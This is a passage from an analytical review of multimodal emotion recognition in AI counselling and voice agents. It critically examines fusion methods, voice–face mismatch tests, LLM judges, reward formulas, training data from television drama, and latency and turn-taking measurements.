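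When a channel is missing or the channels conflict, the model will still give an answer, but it may not be a good one. *EmoMM* (2026), a benchmark for these cases, describes robustness to them as underexplored and cites earlier work in which multimodal models relied too heavily on audio when the channels disagreed. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that audio models relied too heavily on words. The two findings may be compatible, since a recording of speech contains both words and tone.

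The effect of losing a channel depends on which one is lost. *Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Reveals Implicit Identity in Valence-Arousal Features* (2026) replaced either the audio or the video with zeros in a system that estimates valence and arousal. The most robust version of the system weighted each channel by quality and was trained with channels randomly removed. Without audio, its agreement with the labels fell by between 7.5% and 34.4%, depending on the video network. Without video, it fell by between 38.8% and 89.6%. Such a system may therefore estimate a client's emotions poorly when the camera is off, even if the voice is clear.

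Software can easily detect that a camera is off. A badly lit face is a harder problem, because the recogniser keeps producing estimates and nothing marks them as unreliable.

### From probabilities to a point

Many classifiers return probabilities for named emotions, while other parts of a system need valence and arousal. One conversion, which Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use in the voice assistant *Sympatheia*, gives each emotion a fixed position on the two scales, called an anchor. It then averages the anchors, weighted by probability:

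(v, a) = Σₖ pₖ · (vₖ, aₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability of emotion k, and vₖ and aₖ are that emotion's valence and arousal.

Suppose the anchors are happy (0.8, 0.5), sad (−0.7, −0.4), angry (−0.6, 0.7) and neutral (0, 0). A client describes a weekend alone, and the voice classifier returns sad 0.6, neutral 0.3 and angry 0.1. The calculation for the voice is:

valence = 0.6 × (−0.7) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.6) = −0.48

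arousal = 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.7 = −0.17

The client is also smiling, and the face classifier returns happy 0.5, neutral 0.4 and sad 0.1. The same calculation gives the face a valence of 0.33 and an arousal of 0.21.

| | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | −0.48 | −0.17 |
| Face | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Average | −0.075 | 0.02 |

The average is almost exactly neutral, so it hides a client who smiles while sounding sad.

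The conversion can also hide a conflict within one channel. If the classifier assigns equal probabilities to happy and sad for a voice, the result is (0.05, 0.05), close to neutral, whether the client has mixed feelings or the classifier can't distinguish the two emotions. Keeping the original probabilities keeps the conflict visible.

The anchors are also somewhat arbitrary. Dindar and colleagues, who call their own values heuristic, place sadness at (−0.75, −0.65) and happiness at (0.85, 0.35). With their anchors, the voice in the example moves to about (−0.54, −0.31) and the face to (0.35, 0.11). The voice and face still disagree, but in a borderline case a change of anchors might remove the disagreement.

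### Testing for a mismatch

A system can keep the disagreement by measuring it before averaging. Haydarov, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Assisted Psychotherapy*, propose a simple test, which they then used to prompt language models. It flags a segment of speech when

max(|v_voice − v_face|, |a_voice − a_face|) > T

The system flags a segment if either the valence gap or the arousal gap between voice and face exceeds a threshold T, set at 0.5. In the example, the valence gap is 0.81 and the arousal gap is 0.38, so the system flags the segment.

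Haydarov and colleagues chose 0.5 from a plot of the gaps across their 1,441 role-played therapy videos. They describe it as a starting point, not a clinical standard.

The test also leaves out the words. A client who says "I'm fine" with a flat voice and a flat face will pass it, because the voice and face agree. To catch that case, a system would also have to compare the transcript with the voice and face.

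### What a flag can mean

Haydarov and colleagues suggest that a gap may show that a patient "might be subtly withholding their true emotional state", though they acknowledge that they have no access to inner states. Wang and Zhou's warning against reading a mismatch as proof applies here. A patient may, for example, smile out of politeness towards a stranger while openly describing their sadness.

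Often the voice and face estimates will differ because one of the recognisers made an error. Suppose a client's voice and face agree, and each recogniser's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25 on each scale. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of about 0.35. By chance, the valence gap will exceed 0.5 in about 16% of segments, and at least one of the two gaps will do so in about 29%. A session with 100 segments would therefore produce about 29 false flags.

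Systematic differences between recognisers cause further false flags. In Haydarov and colleagues' videos, the voice estimates tended to be more positive and the face estimates more negative. If a voice model reads 0.2 higher than a face model for everyone, a client who sounds slightly happier than they look is flagged once the true gap exceeds 0.3, while a client who looks happier than they sound is flagged only once it exceeds 0.7. This bias makes it harder to detect the client who smiles but sounds sad, whom a counsellor would most want to notice.

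The system could remove many of these errors by subtracting each client's usual mismatch between voice, face and words, requiring a mismatch to last for several segments, and ignoring the face while it is turned away or badly lit. It still couldn't distinguish politeness from concealment, because the two may look and sound identical. The system would have to ask the client, and a client who is concealing something may well deny it.

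### Mismatches in recorded counselling

Mismatches between words and facial expressions appear to be common in ordinary counselling. Tahir, Johnson and colleagues (2025) built the *E-THER* dataset from about five hours of sessions between a clinical psychologist and 18 participants, with 18 sessions in total. The psychologist used person-centred therapy, in which the counsellor listens and reflects without steering the conversation. Trained raters compared what participants said with their facial expressions and found a mismatch in 161 of 789 exchanges (20.4%).

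The raters distinguished two types of mismatch. In minimising, the person looks more distressed than they say they are. In contradiction, the face and the words convey opposite emotions, as when someone looks happy while talking about a sad event. A second psychologist checked 100 exchanges and agreed with the raters in 92% of them on whether there was a mismatch. Agreement on the type of mismatch was 77%.

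So people can recognise a mismatch fairly consistently, but it isn't clear what one means, because nobody asked the participants what they had felt or whether they were holding something back. But if one exchange in five contains a mismatch, it would be strange to treat each as a sign of concealment.

Tahir and colleagues also tested whether the images improved a model's replies. They trained two vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, on 16 of the conversations. Each exchange included a still image of the client, and mismatched exchanges got extra weight. The researchers then trained versions without the images and compared both versions on 60 exchanges from the remaining two conversations. Leaving out the images lowered a score for adherence to person-centred therapy by 8.7% in one model and 8.0% in the other. None of the other three measures changed significantly in either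 model.

This is weak evidence that seeing the face helps. The test set had only two conversations, and no human rated the replies. A program scored them largely by their wording, giving credit for phrases such as "you feel" and "that makes sense". In one printed example, a participant said, "26 years. 27 years." The model trained with images treated this as the person's age and asked how long they had been in the country, and its reply scored 0.433 for responsiveness. The text-only model's reply, "26 years so that must be a long time for you then?", scored 0.300. Many counsellors would probably prefer the second reply.

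### Do mismatches make audio models less accurate?

Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, asked whether a model that receives both words and voice makes more errors when the two disagree. They scored each utterance's words and voice separately for valence, arousal and dominance, using a dictionary of word ratings for the words and a speech model for the voice. A statistical model then converted the distance between the two sets of scores into a probability that the utterance was mismatched. For comparison, two human raters judged 180 utterances. The raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the automatic score correlated reasonably well with their judgements (a rank correlation of 0.65).

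The study used acted sentences, dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, and spontaneous opinion videos. For OpenAI's GPT-audio, a mismatch score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of an error by a factor of 1.25 on the acted sentences, 1.20 on the opinion videos and 1.15 on the sitcom. These figures control for emotion, utterance length and several other variables. The effects are modest. On the sitcom, where GPT-audio was wrong about 42% of the time with a simple prompt, a factor of 1.15 would raise the error rate to about 45%.

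More striking is how little the voice helped outside acted speech. Jing and Laban gave GPT-audio the transcript alone and then the transcript with the recording, under two prompts:

| Material | Prompt | Words only | Words and voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted sentences | Simple | 84.7% | 87.3% |
| Acted sentences | With rules for conflicts | 81.4% | 90.7% |
| Sitcom dialogue | Simple | 59.7% | 58.0% |
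| Sitcom dialogue | With rules for conflicts | 60.6% | 54.0% |

On the sitcom, adding the voice made GPT-audio less accurate, and instructions on how to resolve conflicts made the drop larger. In 23.9% of the mismatched sitcom utterances, the voice pointed to the correct emotion while the words were misleading, but the model apparently couldn't use this information reliably.

Jing and Laban also trained ordinary classifiers on just six numbers for each acted sentence, three for the words and three for the voice. These classifiers did better on mismatched utterances than on matched ones. They could learn patterns in the gap between words and voice, which is the advantage claimed for early fusion. Comparing them with the language models isn't quite fair, since the classifiers had trained on labelled examples of the task and the language models had only a prompt. Still, the result suggests that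 a mismatch needn't be harmful if a system has learned how to interpret it.

The main result is somewhat fragile. For the sitcom, it disappeared when Jing and Laban used a different speech model to compute the score. For the opinion videos, it did not appear in the other two model families, and it was no longer significant when they counted GPT-audio's invalid answers as errors. Among the simpler measures they compared, the valence gap alone, which is half of the test that Haydarov and colleagues propose, predicted errors only on the opinion videos. Here the gap was between words and voice, not voice and face. The dictionary method excluded about a fifth of the sitcom lines, mostly very short ones such as "Okay." Clients in counselling often say "okay", and tone matters most when there are so few words.

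### How much do voice and face add to the words?

The most relevant figures for therapy come from *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (Hallmen, Funk and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 106 recorded sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with 88 patients at a German university clinic. Pretrained models converted each patient's face, voice and words into numbers throughout the session. The researchers summarised each number by its mean, spread, minimum, maximum and median, then used fairly simple statistical models to predict nine questionnaire scales for symptoms, well-being and mood. They tested the models only on patients whose sessions were not in the training data.

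| Channels | Average correlation with the questionnaires | Gain over words alone |
|---|---|---|
| Words | .313 | |
| Words and voice | .337 | .024 |
| Words and face | .392 | .079 |
| Words, voice and face | .406 | .093 |

The words contributed most to the estimate. The face added more than the voice, which added only .014 once the face was included. Squaring the correlations gives a rough idea of the practical difference. Words alone account for about 10% of the variation in the questionnaire scores, and all three channels together account for about 16%. On these figures, a developer choosing between asking clients for camera access and analysing their tone of voice would get more from the camera.

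The gains are uncertain, though, because the results varied between test groups by about as much as the largest gain. Hallmen and colleagues also trained some 380,000 models and picked the best configuration for each scale, which tends to inflate correlations. Having more channels gave them more combinations to pick from. When they used a single configuration for all nine scales, the average correlation fell from .406 to .281.

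"Outcome" also overstates what the system predicted. Patients filled in five of the nine scales just before the session, so for those the system was estimating how they already felt when they arrived. The other four were ratings of the patient's mood during the session, made by the patient or the therapist. Most patients contributed only one session, so the study can't show whether voice, face and words would reveal a particular person's improvement. The patients were also talking to a human therapist, and their faces might show less with a program.

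The study also gives reason to be wary of elaborate fusion when data are scarce. A network that learned through attention which moments of a session to use reached .222, below the .281 of the simple summaries. An earlier version, which estimated valence and arousal for short stretches of the session and predicted the questionnaires from those estimates, reached .078 at best. Hallmen and colleagues mostly blame the small number of sessions, but also think coarse emotion scores discard useful information.

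Even human ratings of valence and arousal can hide a mismatch between a person's words and their face or voice. The annotators of these sessions were told to go by the face and voice when these conflicted with the words. Adding their ratings to the three automatic channels raised the average correlation from .406 to .449, but the difference was not statistically significant.

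## Turning the estimate into a counselling reply

An estimate such as "valence −0.48, arousal −0.17, voice and face disagree" doesn't determine what a program should say. The client who smiled while describing a lonely weekend might need a question about the weekend, a remark about the smile, or a pause. Copying the client's emotion is often wrong, since a counsellor usually slows down with someone who is panicking. Developers have tried writing the estimate into the language model's prompt, training a voice model to use it, and building it into the reward that shapes the model's replies.

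### Adding emotion labels to the prompt

The simplest method adds the estimate to the language model's prompt without changing the model. Haydarov and colleagues tested this on their role-played therapy videos with GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama 3 and Mistral. Each model received part of a session, named a suitable technique and continued as the therapist. One prompt contained only the transcript. A second added emotion labels from the voice and face, such as "sad", to each of the patient's lines, and a third added valence and arousal values instead. The last added the label "emotional dissonance" to lines where voice and face disagreed by more than the threshold.

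Five psychologists rated replies for 100 videos on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with the bare transcript, empathy ratings rose by 0.44 points with labels, 0.39 with numbers and 0.45 with the mismatch flag. The differences between these three were not significant, so the mismatch flag, which needs two recognisers and a threshold, showed no clear advantage over plain labels. Ratings for applicability (whether a reply was relevant and practical) and comprehensiveness did not improve.

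The true average gain in empathy may be smaller than 0.45. Haydarov and colleagues report gains of at most 0.14 for GPT-4o and 0.125 for Gemini with the flag. For the average to reach 0.45, Llama 3 and Mistral would need to have gained more than 0.7 on average, yet the paper describes their trends as similar.

It's also unclear whether the models used the added information about each patient or just responded to the mention of emotion. Every enriched prompt mentions emotion, and that alone may lead a model to write more about feelings. Shuffling the labels between patients would have tested this, but the study had no such control. Three quite different kinds of information produced almost the same gain, as one would expect if most of the gain came from mentioning emotion.

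In one video, a patient fears that colleagues would find them weird and not want to be friends. Given only the transcript, GPT-4o asked what impact that would have, a standard CBT question that continues the therapist's line of questioning. With the flag, it began "I sense some discomfort" and asked what feelings came up. The second reply is warmer but drops the therapist's line of questioning, which may be why empathy improved and applicability did not.

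Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Prompting*, also wrote rules for using the estimate. Commercial software reads the user's face during a typed chat and reports the main emotion over the last three seconds, along with valence and arousal. The researchers prompt the model to respond to the words first, adapt its tone to the numbers, and raise any mismatch between the two as a gentle observation with a question. One rule is to use shorter sentences and a faster pace when arousal is high, which suits an excited user but could make a panicking user feel worse.

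In one chat, a user wrote that something had moved them, but the software reported anger. The model responded to an "underlying emotional tension". This was better than accusing the user of being angry, though there may have been no tension either. Only five people from the researchers' own lab tried the system, and there was no text-only version for comparison. The trial shows that the parts work together, but not that reading the face improved the replies.

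### Disagreement between psychologists and LLM judges

The five psychologists in Haydarov and colleagues' study split into two groups. On empathy, three agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.69) and the other two agreed moderately (0.54), but there was almost no agreement between the groups (about 0.05). The two had doctorates and longer clinical experience, and they gave lower scores, averaging 3.20 across the criteria compared with 3.88 for the other three.

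Some of this disagreement may come from differences in strictness. Two raters can rank every reply in the same order and still have a low kappa if one always scores a point lower. But Haydarov and colleagues also suspect that therapists from different schools of therapy want different things from a reply, and in that case a developer can't use any single score to identify the best reply.

Ratings by psychologists are slow and expensive, so many developers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies. Haydarov and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the replies on the same criteria. Its scores were generally higher than the psychologists', and the correlations between them were very low:

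| Criterion | Correlation between GPT-4o and psychologists |
|---|---|
| Applicability | .11 |
| Empathy | .16 |
| Comprehensiveness | .19 |

A correlation of .16 means that GPT-4o's scores and the human scores share less than 3% of their variation. This is partly because the human raters fell into two camps that disagreed, so no judge could agree closely with both. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and it had written some of the replies it was scoring. A newer judge might do better. Errors on single replies can also cancel out over hundreds of replies, so a judge that scores individual replies poorly may still rank whole systems sensibly.

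LLM judges can also favour replies that merely follow a formula. Stacchio and colleagues chose their system's language model using an LLM judge whose rubric gave top marks to replies that acknowledge the user's feelings, use warm language and ask gentle, open questions. A model can do all of this in every reply without understanding the user.

The risk of bias grows when the judge also helps to train the model. In *Reinforce Trustworthiness in Multimodal Emotional Support System*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues trained their model, MultiMood, with a reward that was half GPT-4o's rating of trustworthiness and half similarity to a reference reply. After this training, GPT-4o's safety score for the model rose from 4.3 to 6.3 and Grok's rose from 6.6 to 7.8, but Claude's stayed at 7.0.

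Le and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4o in both roles may introduce bias. But their four human raters, all graduate students, preferred the trained version overall in 58% of cases, against 21% for each of two alternatives, so the improvement was probably real. How much safer the replies became depends on which judge one believes.

### Sympatheia, a voice model trained to use the estimate

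A prompt can only draw on what a model already does with emotion labels. Dindar and colleagues instead trained a model to use them. Their model, Sympatheia, is a general voice assistant, but the method would also suit a virtual therapist. Sympatheia builds on GLM-4-Voice, an open model that converts speech into a sequence of codes, generates the codes for a spoken reply and turns them back into sound. The user's valence and arousal go into the prompt as two numbers.

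The training data consist of about 18,000 synthetic question-and-reply pairs. A language model wrote the text and a speech synthesiser read it aloud in a suitable tone. In roughly 12,000 pairs, the question itself expresses the user's state, with about 1,000 examples for each of twelve states, including neutral. The other 6,000 come from 500 neutral questions, each paired with twelve different replies. Since the question is identical in all twelve pairs, the model can learn which reply to give only from the valence and arousal values.

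The model is meant to answer an angry user in a calm, firm voice and an anxious user in a soft, steady one, rather than copy their emotion, though it does return an excited user's excitement. During training, Dindar and colleagues removed the valence and arousal values at random from a third of the non-neutral examples. This forces the model to pick up emotion from the speech as well, so that it can still respond to it when the camera is off.

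To test the model, they compared its replies with and without an emotional cue from outside the speech. An LLM judge, Qwen3-Omni, scored the replies from 1 to 5:

| Source of the cue | With cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces (offline) | 3.64 | 1.92 |
| Live recordings of faces | 3.39 | 1.98 |
| Written descriptions of emotional experiences | 3.57 | 1.63 |
| Correct values, when the voice is already emotional | 4.85 | 4.74 |

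For the offline test, the researchers paired estimates from photographs with unrelated neutral questions. In the live test, ten volunteers asked neutral questions while acting out emotions shown on a screen. Because the emotions were acted, the live score probably overstates what a camera would add in counselling.

The judge was also given the emotion the user was supposed to have, and scored how well the reply adapted to it. Without the cue, Sympatheia received a neutral question and had little chance of guessing the emotion. Since the scoring guide gives a 1 to replies that ignore the emotion, a low score was nearly inevitable. The comparison shows that information from the face affects the reply, but not that it makes the reply more helpful.

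The last row of the table suggests that the extra cue matters mainly when the voice reveals little about the speaker's feelings. The written descriptions worked about as well as the photographs, so a program that asks how someone feels may not need a camera.

The judging criteria favour replies that clearly address the emotion, which can produce strange results. In one test, the system prompt described the user as disgusted, and the user asked what people usually do on a rainy day. Sympatheia began, "It's totally valid to feel revolted by rain", though the user hadn't complained about the rain. If a real recogniser misclassified a squint as disgust, the user could get the same reply and would have no idea why.

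Dindar and colleagues also tested how errors in the estimate affect the model's replies by adding random noise to both values. The score fell from 4.32 without noise to 3.79 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and to 3.30 at 0.5. More than half of the loss came with the first 0.1, and real recognisers probably make larger errors than that. Even with the noisiest cue, the model scored well above its score with no cue. These scores are averages, so they can't be used to tell whether most replies were slightly off or a few were badly wrong.

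Human raters also liked the system. Twenty people recruited online rated replies from seven voice models, knowing which emotion the user was meant to feel. Sympatheia averaged 3.86, ahead of Qwen3-Omni at 3.32 and the original GLM-4-Voice at 2.23. The LLM judge ranked the models in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of about .7.

The judge was less reliable about particular emotions. Of the twelve emotions, people scored Sympatheia's replies to anger highest (4.71), whereas the judge scored them second-lowest (3.59). With only about ten human ratings per emotion, this gap could be partly chance, but it still suggests caution about using a judge to find out which clients a system serves badly. The judge also comes from the same Qwen family as the models that wrote and voiced the training data, and Dindar and colleagues warn that it may favour that family's style.

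### DELTA, a team of models that questions the recording

*DELTA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the task among five language models, called agents. One agent asks questions about what is visible, such as whether the client is avoiding eye contact, and another asks about the voice. A third agent, which has access to the recording, answers them. After two rounds of questions, a fourth agent condenses the answers into a summary modelled on the mental state examination, a psychiatrist's structured description of a patient's appearance, speech, mood and thinking. The fifth writes the reply from this summary and a description of the case.

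The questions, answers and summary give developers a record to check, which a model that goes from recording to reply in one pass doesn't provide. But the agent that writes the reply doesn't receive the client's recording, so it can't detect the mistake if the third agent wrongly reports a trembling voice.

Yang and colleagues compared DELTA with a single prompt, using six models to write the replies. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored individual replies for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety, which together give a quality score out of 100. A separate attunement score measures how closely the emotions in the reply match the client's.

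| Model writing the reply | Quality, single prompt | Quality, DELTA | Attunement, single prompt | Attunement, DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.07 | 83.41 | 38.30 | 42.40 |
| GPT-4o | 73.54 | 76.28 | 36.85 | 37.02 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.32 | 75.89 | 39.72 | 40.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.68 | 71.44 | 38.46 | 39.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.06 | 69.62 | 44.17 | 43.56 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 60.01 | 66.38 | 42.89 | 43.77 |

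The questions and the summary alone raised quality for all six models. Yang and colleagues added reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and a reward makes its better attempts more likely, only for Qwen3 8B. Its quality score then rose from 75.89 to 77.31. GPT-5.2 scored higher than that with a single prompt, so for a developer the choice of model matters more than the extra training.

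In Yang and colleagues' table, Mistral's attunement fell slightly under DELTA, but its quality rose from 66.06 to 69.62. This contradicts their text, which says both scores fell and uses Mistral as an example to support their argument that attunement predicts quality.

The single-prompt scores don't support the argument either. Mistral had the highest attunement of the six models and the second-lowest quality, while GPT-5.2 had the highest quality and the second-lowest attunement. Across all six, the two scores correlate at about −.77. This gives no reason to think that attunement raises quality, though six models are too few to establish that it lowers quality.

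### Does DELTA's reward favour echoing distress?

This matters because the attunement score is also the reward in DELTA's reinforcement learning. For each training example, the reply agent writes four candidate replies, and training makes those with higher scores more likely in future. To calculate the score, emotion classifiers turn the client's voice, face and words into three sets of probabilities over eight emotions. A text classifier does the same for the reply. The reward is

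r(y) = Σₘ wₘ · (1 − D(p_y, pₘ)) / Σₘ wₘ

Here p_y holds the probabilities for reply y, pₘ those for the client's channel m, and wₘ is the channel's weight. The three weights are equal. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares both sets of probabilities with their average, a:

D(p, q) = √(½ · KL(p‖a) + ½ · KL(q‖a)), where KL(p‖a) = Σ p · log₂(p / a)

With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities that don't overlap at all.

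Suppose that all three channels rate the client as 0.8 sad and 0.2 calm. A reply with the same mixture has a distance of 0 and earns the maximum reward of 1. For a reply that is 0.2 sad and 0.8 calm, the average is 0.5 for each emotion, and the calculation is:

KL = 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.278

The other KL term is the same by symmetry, so D = √0.278 ≈ 0.53 and the reward is about 0.47. For an evenly balanced reply, the reward is about 0.73. The reward rises as the reply gets sadder, until the reply is exactly as sad as the client.

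Yang and colleagues aim for emotional attunement "without rigid mirroring", and they argue that comparing whole sets of probabilities, instead of single labels, achieves it. This does make the reward more gradual, since a half-sad reply still gets some reward. But a reply that exactly copies the user's emotions still scores highest. Dindar and colleagues handled this better by specifying which kind of response suits each emotion.

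The effect depends on what the text classifier counts as sad. If it gives "That sounds lonely, and I'm sorry" a high sadness score, the reward would encourage the model to name the client's feeling, as counsellors do. But "It does sound hopeless" might score just as high, and the formula has no term that separates concern from despair. The rise in Qwen3's quality score suggests that training did not make its replies gloomy. Its safety score doesn't help answer the question, because it was already 100 before training.

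The formula also handles emotional mismatch badly. Suppose a client says "I'm fine" with a calm face and a sad voice, so that the words and face are each 0.2 sad and 0.8 calm, while the voice is 0.8 sad and 0.2 calm. A reply that copies the words and face scores 1 on those two channels and 0.47 on the voice, an average of 0.82. A balanced reply averages 0.73, and one that copies the voice averages 0.65. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to a calm reply that disregards the voice, which is the channel a counsellor would want to ask about.

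### Learning from television drama and role play

DELTA and MultiMood were both trained on MESC, a dataset introduced in *Towards Multimodal Emotional Support Conversation Systems* (Chu, Liao and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,019 dialogues come from the first three seasons of *In Treatment*, an American television drama that follows a psychotherapist through sessions with his patients and with his own therapist. The dataset contains 28,762 utterances, with sound, video and text. Each utterance has one of seven emotion labels, and the therapists' lines are also labelled with one of ten strategies, such as an open question or an interpretation.

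GPT-3.5 produced the first set of labels, but only about 25% were correct. Graduate students then watched the clips and corrected the labels. Their final agreement on emotions was moderate (a kappa of 0.57).

Training on a drama avoids the confidentiality problem of using real sessions, and Chu and colleagues note that a director of clinical psychology at the Shanghai Mental Health Center has analysed the show's case material. But scriptwriters decide what the patients feel, and actors make it visible to an audience. A model trained on their performances may misread real clients, whose feelings can be harder to detect.

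The therapist's lines also have to serve the plot. About 12% of therapist utterances in MESC are self-disclosure, which real therapists tend to use sparingly, and a program that imitates these lines may describe experiences it never had. Fear accounts for fewer than 1% of emotion labels, even though anxiety is one of the most common reasons people seek help. MultiMood's reward reinforces the script's influence, because the reference replies used in training come from the show. Le and colleagues concede that such material lacks authenticity.

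The fictional therapists rarely mirror their patients' emotions. Le and colleagues report that about 90% of the therapist emotion labels are neutral. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025), which describes another model trained on MESC, treats this as reflecting good clinical practice. Under DELTA's reward, a reply that the classifier rated as entirely neutral would earn 0 with an entirely sad client. The comparison is imperfect because MESC's labels take face and voice into account, while DELTA's reward is based only on the reply's text. Even so, the reward seems to discourage the model from being as neutral as the therapists it is learning from.

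Haydarov and colleagues' videos are closer to ordinary counselling, and 90% of the mental health experts surveyed agreed that they resemble real therapy. But the videos are role plays from YouTube, and half last under three minutes. Many were made to demonstrate a technique, and in a demonstration the client usually cooperates and the technique usually works.

Another limitation of testing with scripts and recordings is that the person on screen can't react to the program's reply, because their next line is already fixed. Raters can judge whether "I sense some discomfort" sounds empathic, but they can't tell whether it would have led that patient to say more or to change the subject.

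## Running the conversation in real time

Developers working with a script or a recording have unlimited time to produce each reply, but a live client expects a prompt one. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) cites research on ten languages in which the most common gap between speakers was under 200 milliseconds. People can only answer that fast by planning a reply while the other person is still talking. Most voice agents start preparing theirs after the client has stopped. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, suggests that delays of up to about a second still feel fluid.

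### One turn against the clock

Many voice agents are chains, in which one program transcribes the speech, an LLM writes a reply and a third program reads it aloud. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) adds up the client's wait roughly as follows:

wait = detecting the end of the turn + final transcript + first words from the LLM + first synthesised sound + playback delay

Popoca Moran and colleagues timed two such chains, built with the frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, by playing the same recorded Spanish lines to both. The calls were negotiations over freight prices, but virtual therapists use the same kind of software. The Pipecat chain took a median of 1.81 seconds to answer when the reply needed no outside tool, such as a price check. The LLM took about 0.69 seconds of that to produce its first words. The transcript was ready after 0.23 seconds and added almost nothing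 to the wait, because the system was still checking whether the speaker had finished. A tool call added about a second.

The LiveKit chain was slower, mainly because its audio travelled over the internet to a server and back. Neither framework's own figures include this kind of travel time, and they were 9% (Pipecat) and 22% (LiveKit) lower than the delay the listener experienced. A company that quotes its software's internal delay may therefore understate how long its clients wait.

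Estimating emotion also takes time, and the result can only influence a reply if it arrives before the LLM starts writing. *Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual therapist that avoids the extra wait by analysing each statement while it composes the answer. The analysis takes 1.93 seconds on average, and its results inform the reply after that one. If a cheerful client suddenly becomes tearful, the LLM receives the new words immediately, but the emotion scores sent with them come from the previous turn.

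Mind Companion also saves time by passing text to the speech synthesiser as the LLM writes it. GPT-5.2 took an average of 5.18 seconds to write a complete reply, but the client can hear the beginning long before that. Kamber and colleagues say the response begins "almost immediately" but don't report how long the first sound takes. The synthetic voice then goes to an animation program, which returns matching lip movements and facial expressions.

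The virtual-reality counsellor in *Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026) runs its stages one after another. Over 12 logged turns, it started speaking an average of 1.54 seconds after it had the final transcript. The client waited longer than that because the system first had to detect the end of the turn and finish the transcript.

### Pauses that look like endings

Suppose a client says "I miss my father", stays silent for three seconds, and then adds "but I was relieved when he died." A counsellor would probably wait through the silence. A program that replies after one second would offer sympathy for the loss before the client continues, which might make the relief harder to admit.

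*Everything Counts* (2025) describes the common method behind this mistake. A voice activity detector measures the client's silence, and the system treats the turn as over once the silence passes a set length. Checking the words as well may not help, because a client can pause after a complete sentence, such as "I miss my father," and still have more to say.

Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between replying quickly and interrupting in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, using six Turkish video calls. An agent with a fixed timeout would have to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to interrupt no more than 10% of the pauses within a turn. Adding a language model that judged whether the words sounded finished shortened the wait by only about 0.1 seconds. The median pause in these ordinary conversations was half a second, and therapy clients may well pause for longer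 when thinking about something painful.

Facial cues improved detection in one of the two classifiers tested, but only when the speakers had also appeared in the training recordings. With new speakers, facial cues added almost nothing. A camera might therefore not solve the problem in a first session, when the client is new to the system.

One of the 20 participants in Gomez and colleagues' study complained that the virtual counsellor started talking during a pause for thought, and another reported being cut off mid-sentence several times. The researchers found that such breakdowns made the counsellor seem less responsive, even when its prompt called for validation and active listening.

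A therapy developer could choose a longer timeout, since a slow reply usually does less harm than an interruption, but standard benchmarks discourage this. *EVA-Bench* (2026) labels an ordinary reply late if it takes 2.75 seconds or more, so a counsellor's three-second pause after a painful disclosure would count as late.

### Models that take in speech directly

When a chain turns the student's "I'm fine" into text, it loses the delivery. Adding an emotion estimate restores only part of it, because a label like "sad, 0.6" carries much less information than the sound.

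Direct speech models take in audio and produce audio. Earlier ones relied on a separate detector to tell them when the client had finished speaking. Newer full-duplex models can listen while they speak and don't need a detector to trigger a reply. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), GPT-Live decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt. A model that receives the client's tone may still not use it well, and the audio models in earlier tests relied heavily on the words.

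GPT-Live was not clearly faster than the chains when Popoca Moran and colleagues gave all three systems the same recordings:

| Median wait | Pipecat chain | LiveKit chain | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 2.62 s | 3.09 s | 2.44 s |
| Replies without a tool call | 1.81 s | 2.11 s | 2.15 s |
| First sound of any kind | 2.60 s | 3.07 s | 2.13 s |

The difference between Pipecat and GPT-Live over all replies could be due to chance. According to its own timestamps, GPT-Live began to answer about 0.8 seconds after the speaker finished, and most of the remaining wait came from sending audio to OpenAI's service and back. Pipecat also had an advantage because it ran on the same computer as the test program.

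The systems differed more in how they handled a listener's "ok" or "uh-huh". With default settings, both chains stopped talking at almost every such sound and often treated it as an answer. In 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls, an "ok" spoken over the agent ended in a recorded price agreement. This never happened in GPT-Live's 15 calls. The numbers are small, but the same error in counselling could lead a system to treat a client's "mm" as consent to an exercise.

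Direct models are also harder to inspect than chains, which leave a record at each stage. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that GPT-Live supplies transcripts and the text of its replies. But if GPT-Live answers a flat "I'm fine" too brightly, that text won't show whether the model missed the tone or detected it and responded badly.

Even the transcript involves some guesswork. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that in ChatGPT, a server uses partial transcripts and timing to divide overlapping speech into messages. The words of the newest message and the speaker it is attributed to can still change.

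### SimSensei and its interviewer, Ellie

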